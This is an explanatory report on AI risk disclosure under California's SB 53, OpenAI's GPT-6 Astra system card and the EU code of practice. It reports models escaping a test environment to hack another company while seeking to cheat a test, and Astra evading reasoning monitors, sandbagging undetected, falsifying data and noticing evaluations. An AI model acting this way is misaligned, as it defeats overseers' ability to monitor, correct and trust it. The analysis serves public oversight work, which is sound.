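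These reviews were more useful than a simple endorsement because METR could agree with the rating and still dispute the reasoning. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done so, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. The report also contains a review by Claude, which raised the concern that training might have affected the alignment tests. A model's favourable review of an argument about its own trustworthiness is weak evidence, but a specific criticism from it is still worth checking.

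Anthropic labels the public version as redacted. In an April risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it removed text to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets, which are nearly the same exceptions that companies had reserved for themselves in Seoul. The company's technical staff and some outside reviewers can see the redacted text, and Anthropic asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate.

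For its November review, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything from it and whether the findings depended on that material. This is a good rule because readers then know whether the conclusion depends on evidence they can't see.

Mowshowitz had expected little from these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, including mistakes such as letting agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring. A company that published only the word "low" would have avoided most of the objections in this debate, but outsiders could not have identified the weaknesses in its reasoning.

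### Evan Hubinger's two estimates

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. This must have looked like a contradiction to anyone who had just read that Anthropic considered the risk low.

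In the same post, Hubinger wrote that the risk "from present models is low", according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He was worried instead about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which could arise if AI systems repeatedly improve their successors. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align such a system.

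Both estimates can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose today's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years and, if it arrives, a 25% chance that it kills everyone. The total risk is about 12.5%, almost all of it from systems that do not exist yet. The Risk Report rates the risk from today's models, while Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of the total.

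The two estimates partly overlap. Several of Anthropic's eight pathways involve a present model corrupting safety research or the training of its successors, so "low" covers some ways today's models could make later ones more dangerous. It doesn't cover a well-behaved model that helps researchers build superintelligence sooner, which falls under the section on automated AI research. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its warning threshold in that area.

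## California's SB 53 and its rules for publishing risk assessments

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, partly because he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, and Newsom warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A clean test result can also give people a false sense of security if they take it as proof that a model is safe.

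SB 1047, the bill that SB 53 eventually replaced, would have required much more than publication. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to take safety precautions before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer whose model hurt people or damaged property could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30% for repeat offences.

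After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a different approach. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The experts summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They argued that companies know the most about their own models, so they should disclose what they know about the risks, and independent people should check it. They cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because it knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it.

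SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, made disclosing AI risk assessments a legal requirement but included very little provision for checking them.

### Who must report, and on which dangers

The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and improved with another 3 × 10²⁵ would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and be covered. The main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table summarises the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

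| | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| By the time of release | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and other steps under the safety framework |
| Safety framework | Not required | Publish it, follow it, review it every year and explain major changes within 30 days |
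| Internal use | Nothing | Confidential summaries of risk assessments to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Same |
| Maximum civil penalty | None in the act | $1 million per violation |

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, because the computing threshold is the same and the revenue test narrows the main duties further. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups made this point before the final vote. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model, an example the 2025 expert report had used to caution against thresholds based on company size. The committee justified the revenue test by saying that richer companies can afford heavier duties. That is fair to start-ups but unrelated to how dangerous their models are.

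The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The law excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in share prices as damage.

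Many effects that people would like to know about in advance fall outside this definition. A developer doesn't have to report that its model can do most of an accountant's work. The law also probably doesn't cover a criminal gang that uses a model to attack 1,000 hospitals and does $2 million of damage to each. The damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to $1 billion, and people would be directing the model throughout.

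The law requires only summaries, even for the risks it covers. A developer might try to satisfy it in four sentences: "We assessed the model for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks. All results were below our thresholds. One outside organisation took part. We applied our standard safeguards." A court might find this insufficient, but the law sets no minimum level of detail. The developer doesn't have to give the number of test questions, the scores of human experts or the effort spent on drawing out the model's capabilities, all of which the STREAM standard includes. If no outsider tested the model, the developer only has to disclose that.

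### How much warning the public gets

A developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a model, so the public may get no advance notice. When Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only selected organisations had the model, so everyone else had time to prepare. The same card would still have met California's deadline if Anthropic had released the model to everyone that day.

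A report published on release day can still be an early indicator, because many of a model's effects on society take months to appear. The report is too late only for people the model could harm immediately, such as the maintainers of software it can break into.

The duty to publish also applies only once a model is released. Under the law, giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate a model does not count as release. This exception is sensible, because otherwise companies would have a reason to keep outside testers away. But it also means outsiders can have access to a model for months before the public hears of it. It is less clear whether the exception covers a company that uses an unreleased model to search its own software for flaws, as Anthropic's partners did, since this is arguably ordinary use.

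The public receives no risk assessments for models that stay inside the company. Large developers must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Only staff who need the summaries may see them, and the state's public records law does not cover them. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, without naming companies, but it does not have to report on internal use. If three developers told the office in the same quarter that their internal models had become much better at designing pathogens, officials would know that a dangerous ability was spreading through the industry, while hospitals and vaccine makers would remain unaware.

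The industry groups opposed even the confidential summaries, arguing that hackers or foreign governments might steal them. They quoted a passage from the 2025 expert report as a warning against this level of disclosure. But the passage says that companies can publish general details about risks "without undermining security" and should be careful with specific vulnerabilities. I think it supports a short public summary more than secrecy.

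### The ban on misleading statements

The Assembly committee warned in its analysis that voluntary model cards "can create the false impression" that some models are safer than others, because the cards vary so much in detail. SB 53 requires every large developer to cover the same topics, but each can decide how much to write and can publish a system card instead of a separate report. As a result, the cards will probably vary in detail as much as before.

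The law's more direct protection is a ban on materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban should cover launch announcements and interviews, where most people hear about a model, because it is not limited to transparency reports. It does not cover journalists, who can still describe an AI as "cleared as safe" in a headline about an accurate model card.

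Developers have a defence if a statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still break the law.

The ban on false or misleading statements is easier to enforce for measurements than for judgements. Suppose a model solved 22 of 40 hacking tasks and its developer reported 12. Anyone who repeated the test could show that the report was false. If the developer wrote instead that the risk of a serious cyberattack was low, the state would have to show that this view was unreasonable or that the company didn't believe it, which would probably take internal documents or a whistleblower. Suppose another developer tests its model for a single afternoon and writes, "We found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability." That is literally true, and it is misleading only if readers would assume that the company had tested more thoroughly.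 The law doesn't require the company to disclose how thorough its testing was.

The law also does not require developers to state how uncertain their results are. As the earlier calculation showed, a clean result might leave a 5% or a 13% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, depending on how good the test is. A developer could truthfully summarise both results in the same words.

### More accurate or merely vaguer

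A company can respond to such a ban by checking its claims more carefully or by making claims too vague to check. A cautious lawyer might well prefer "We take cyber risk seriously and have applied appropriate safeguards" to "The model solved 12 of 40 tasks", because the specific figure could turn out to be wrong.

The size of the penalty gives companies little reason to do either. The maximum of $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developers that can face it, those with revenue just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. A company that thought it had a one in ten chance of paying the maximum would face an expected cost of $100,000. A public accusation of lying about a catastrophe would probably cost it more in lost customers and investors.

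The good-faith defence probably reduces the pressure on companies to be vague, although it looks like a loophole. A company that estimates a 5% chance of attackers breaking through its filters needs to know that it will not have broken the law just because somebody later succeeds. Without the defence, it would be safer not to publish an estimate.

So far the leading developers have not become noticeably vaguer. In August 2026 Anthropic published 186 pages on risk, including an account of its own mistakes, and by September the average system card was longer than 30,000 words. But some of these companies published long documents before the law existed, so these documents are weak evidence that the ban has made the companies more accurate. The bigger danger is short statements that are true but incomplete, such as Anthropic's sentence that the risk "remains" low. The good-faith defence would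 probably protect most such statements.

The law lets companies redact published documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The industry groups objected that it would be better not to require companies to disclose confidential information. Without that requirement, however, readers couldn't tell whether a report was short because the company had withheld information.

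The use of summaries weakens the redaction rule. A company that blacks out a bad test result has to explain the redaction, but leaving the result out of a summary doesn't count as redacting it, so the company doesn't have to explain the omission. The state could sue only if the omission made the summary misleading.

Under SB 53, no official approves a transparency report or the model it describes, so a company that publishes one has only met a duty to publish. This is the law's best protection against misreading, because there is no official seal for people to misunderstand. But a company could still advertise that it "complies with California's AI safety law", and many customers would take that to mean the state had checked the model.

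### Companies that set their own exam

Large developers write their own safety frameworks and must follow them. A framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, when it applies safeguards and how it uses third parties. The law doesn't set any of these thresholds.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, published in late 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that a company could comply by declaring that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If a company finds a serious catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the law does not require it to reduce that risk. The company's own framework might require it to act, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

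The law can therefore punish a company for promising too much. A developer that promises an outside test of every new model but skips it once could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A rival that promises outside tests "where appropriate" and never commissions any has probably broken no promise. Companies that care about their reputation may still make demanding promises, but the law makes those promises riskier.

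ARI's other main criticism was that nobody routinely checks whether companies do what they promised. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The 2025 expert report had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

ARI called SB 53 a good first step but argued against copying it into federal law. Some of its criticism is weaker when applied to California. For example, ARI feared that Congress would take years to update an outdated law, but California's legislators proposed a major revision of SB 53 just over 14 months after Newsom signed it.

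*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is more favourable. It presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Making companies disclose what they know gives legislators evidence to base the next law on.

This is a good argument for SB 53 as a first law, but it depends on the evidence being reliable. Singer and colleagues write that the approach also gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, which seems to overstate what SB 53 does. Officials can read the reports they receive, and the Attorney General can sue. But the act doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a model, demand the data behind a summary or order a new test. The Carnegie report concludes that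 California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. It also leaves open some basic choices, such as how detailed a framework should be. Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, had helped lead the expert group whose approach it defends and has since joined Anthropic, as the report discloses.

### What legislators cut

The bill was stricter a few months before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns, and several of these changes directly affect whether published assessments give early warning or are misread as safety guarantees.

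The most important cut for early warning was the earlier version's requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Under the final version, only the state receives these assessments, as confidential summaries.

Legislators also removed the main method of checking the reports. According to CSIS, in July 2025 they added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but dropped it before the final text. The audits would have started in 2030. Large developers now only have to disclose how much outsiders were involved in their risk assessments.

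The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the ban on misleading statements gained a good-faith defence. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature had passed that summer allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The California industry groups still thought $1 million was excessive for an error that might be only paperwork, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a mistake before facing a penalty. A correction period would make sense for a missing web link, but not for a false statement about a model that millions of people already use.

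SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger or a violation. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover an outside tester who finds that a system card misrepresents the results.

Anthropic supported the final bill. In a letter to the legislature, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did, and that without them competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law's clearest benefit is probably that it makes it harder for any large developer to stop publishing, though it does little to make the most open companies disclose more.

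### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it. The attack did not trigger any disclosure rule in California, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

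Under SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Any other harm has to come from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Breaking into another company's computers therefore does not qualify unless the consequences are extreme.

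Legislators also narrowed this definition late, limiting some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. That made the law simpler to apply but much less useful as a warning system. People need to know when a model escapes and hurts nobody, because they can still act before the next incident.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin reports that no other major AI developer had asked for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted it to cover models during training and evaluation, and wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

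The request may have been partly self-interested. Darren Kimura, a technology executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that smaller competitors might not be able to afford such rules. OpenAI itself said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the gap is real whatever the company's motives, and its proposal would address a central weakness of SB 53, which is that most of the law's public duties begin only when a model comes out. The proposal was mainly about monitoring and security, however, so officials might learn of an escape sooner, but the public would not necessarily.

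### The law in December 2026

SB 53 has not changed. Only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue to enforce its penalties. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of violating the law, but no court appears to have ruled on what counts as a misleading statement or an adequate summary. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers.

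Two related laws are in place, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Newsom now wants to go much further. In September he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations, which he released on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, require developers to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. These recommendations resemble parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. Newsroom America's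 *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced a bill to revise it. The table compares the bill with SB 53, using her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and, for the computing threshold, Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*.

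| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Risk assessment | Summary due by release | Assessment required before internal use and before release |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
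| Independent checks | Optional | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside large developers |

AB 1 would also extend incident reporting to escapes like those of the summer, and would let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to disclose information about a critical incident. In arguing for the bill, Bauer-Kahan says the public knows about those escapes mostly because companies volunteered the information. The bill would help officials and evaluators learn about dangerous models sooner. It would do less to prevent the public from misreading assessments, because clearer public summaries would still depend on someone requiring developers to state how uncertain their conclusions are.

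Bonta is sponsoring AB 1 and a second, more drastic bill. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the second bill would add transparency requirements and limit the computing resources developers can use for some purposes. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but would not have endorsed a bill like the second a year ago, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

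Congress could block these state measures. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. SB 53 already stops applying wherever federal law overrides it. Even if Congress does not act, a California bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of the legislature voted for an earlier date.

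## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the complaint that risk ratings were missing

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires it to follow that framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule with several models, including its most capable, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had warned the public about Astra's hacking ability weeks before the release and had published a long system card. But according to Midas, the card left out risk ratings that OpenAI had committed to in May.

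### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and its main ratings are "High" and "Critical". The company decides which risks to include. For example, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025.

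Midas first complained in February 2026, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI replied that a model with high hacking ability needed extra safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which the company believed this one could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI therefore explained its interpretation of the rule in the same report in which it applied the rule.

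On 28 May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI defined risk tiers for three of these four categories.

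| Tier | Cyber offence | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps about as much as public sources, or gives useful technical help with known attacks | Helps little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for example by automating attacks on fairly well-defended targets | Helps someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat | Roughly matches a human expert on long tasks, and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning |
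| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

The frameworks overlap most on cyber offence, where Tier 3 has almost the same definition as "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework. Anyone who knows that Astra is Critical in this area can work out that it belongs in Tier 3.

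If OpenAI leaves out the tier for loss of control, readers cannot work it out from another rating because, according to Midas, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. The framework does cover self-improvement, which is one way people could lose control of a model, but a model could also deceive its monitors or take forbidden actions without improving itself. This gap is the main reason the dispute is about loss of control. Interest in the category was also high because OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July and hacked another company.

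### The warning before Astra's release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. Defenders had 27 days from the first warning before the release, much less time than the public had after the April card for Claude Mythos Preview. At first, however, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work.

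Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Anthropic's Firefox test of Mythos Preview had left out the sandbox. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

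The security company Irregular, an outside tester, also found a large improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "elite" category. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

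These are measurements of what Astra can do. OpenAI also wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under the Preparedness Framework. One piece of evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one in 12, so OpenAI's assurance also depends on the filters and monitoring around the model.

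### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

On 14 September Forlini reported Midas's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them in any category. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, argued that the law lets companies choose their own rules but that they then "have to follow through".

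OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It pointed to the findings in its system cards and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new framework explains how those practices fit specific legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had described the relationship between the two frameworks in much the same way when it announced the new one in May, before the complaint.

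OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports Midas on the basic facts. The overview and the sections on alignment and monitoring, where a reader would look for a judgement about loss of control, contain no tier. OpenAI revised the card several times that month, but the change log up to 29 September lists no such addition.

But OpenAI promised less in the framework than Forlini's article suggests. The article describes a tier for each model in all four categories, but OpenAI defined no tiers for harmful manipulation. It called its approach to that risk "exploratory" and said monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand. It also called the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The article also implies that the framework lists separate safeguards for each tier, which it does not.

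The wording also lets OpenAI argue that it kept its promise. The company committed to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It said it would publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but did not expressly say that these would include the tier. It could therefore have assigned Astra a tier internally, without publishing it, and still have complied with the framework as written.

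The reply about the Preparedness Framework is weaker. In the May document, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as the one it had adopted under California's SB 53. It also wrote that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessment results. If the tier is one of those results, a summary without it omits something important. If OpenAI decided that a tier was not practicable for Astra, it could have said so.

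Midas's argument is therefore good but not conclusive. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by adding a few sentences that gave a provisional tier for loss of control and explained the reasons for it.

OpenAI also promised in the framework to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning, but it did not promise to publish this record. Readers might learn more from the record than from the tier, because it would show them what to watch for after release.

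### How anyone noticed

The card contains dozens of charts, so few readers would suspect that anything was missing. Midas could identify the gap because OpenAI had published a list of categories and tiers in May. If Astra had come out in April with the same card, people could have complained that OpenAI should rate loss of control, but not that it had said it would.

In the section on monitoring, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it does not give the limit. If the next model is even harder to monitor, outsiders will not be able to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

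### Which tier Astra might belong in

The card has a lot of evidence about loss of control, even without the rating. Much of it concerns the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI uses other AI models to check this reasoning for misbehaviour. These checks work less well if the model being checked can control what it writes there.

To measure this control, testers gave models a problem and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and lowercase letters or to think about something else. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered the question correctly.

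In another test, OpenAI told Astra to do a normal coding job in a copy of the company's systems while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as switching off monitoring. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that had access only to its reasoning, but a highly sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, it could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this.

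This evidence could support either Tier 1 or Tier 2. The case for Tier 1 is that the testers had told Astra to deceive them, and the best monitor caught almost all of the sabotage. The case for Tier 2 is that the model could fool several kinds of monitor, including some that read its reasoning. The choice depends largely on what OpenAI means by "reliably", and a published tier would have shown how the company interpreted its definition.

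The evidence on whether Astra would misbehave without being told to is also mixed. OpenAI's summary describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test, the models worked on extremely hard hacking problems while an easier but forbidden target was available. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

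The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a different result when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs the model went outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software under a false identity. An explicit ban on using the internet reduced this to two of 500 runs. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra went outside the exercise more often than earlier OpenAI models. So the model can be better aligned on average but behave worse in a situation that resembles the July escape.

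Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, which had three days to test the model, had the same problem. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

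On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment section that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's much shorter *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, reports the same improvements in alignment without this warning, although it clearly states that Astra is harder to monitor.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

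No regulator appears to have ruled on the missing tiers. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the July hack, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026).

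The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. He also alleges that the July attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when the victim contacted it.

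The suit is therefore partly about misleading safety assurances, though these concerned how OpenAI ran its tests rather than what the tests found. They matter to anyone reading a system card, because a developer that cannot contain a model during testing may cause harm before it has results to publish.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. The number is hard to interpret without those details, because a brief visit to a forbidden website is much less serious than an attack on another company. If the allegation is correct, the public learned the number from a lawsuit, even though a risk assessment of loss of control should draw on such incidents and OpenAI's framework lists investigations of serious incidents among its sources.

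### OpenAI's own standards

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of another Astra model because it did not meet the company's standards. This is some evidence that those standards affect OpenAI's decisions, since a company gives up more by cancelling a release than by adding a caveat to a document. The cancellation does not explain why the risk tiers were missing.

OpenAI has published its definition of the Critical rating for hacking, so outsiders can compare their own results with it. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan an attack, carry it out and recover from setbacks. The average success rate on this test rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. Astra also solved 20 of 22 smaller tasks at least once. However, the definition requires success against well-defended targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges, so these results support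 the rating but are not enough to confirm it.

Nobody can check OpenAI's judgement on loss of control in the same way, because the company has not published one.

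## The EU code of practice, with a full report for the regulator and a summary for the public

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each of their most powerful models, including why they consider its risks acceptable. They have to publish at most a summary, and sometimes nothing. The AI Office may therefore know the loss-of-control tier of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not publish.

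### The models and duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the criteria, and that the Commission must publish a list of the models that do.

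The Washington research centre CSET lists four duties for these developers: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model from hackers and thieves. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Act leaves most of the detail unspecified. Much of that detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission.

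Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties, but under Article 55 of the Act they must show the Commission that they meet them in another adequate way. CSET writes that regulators will assume signatories who follow the code comply with the Act, which reduces the signatories' paperwork. According to the code, however, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

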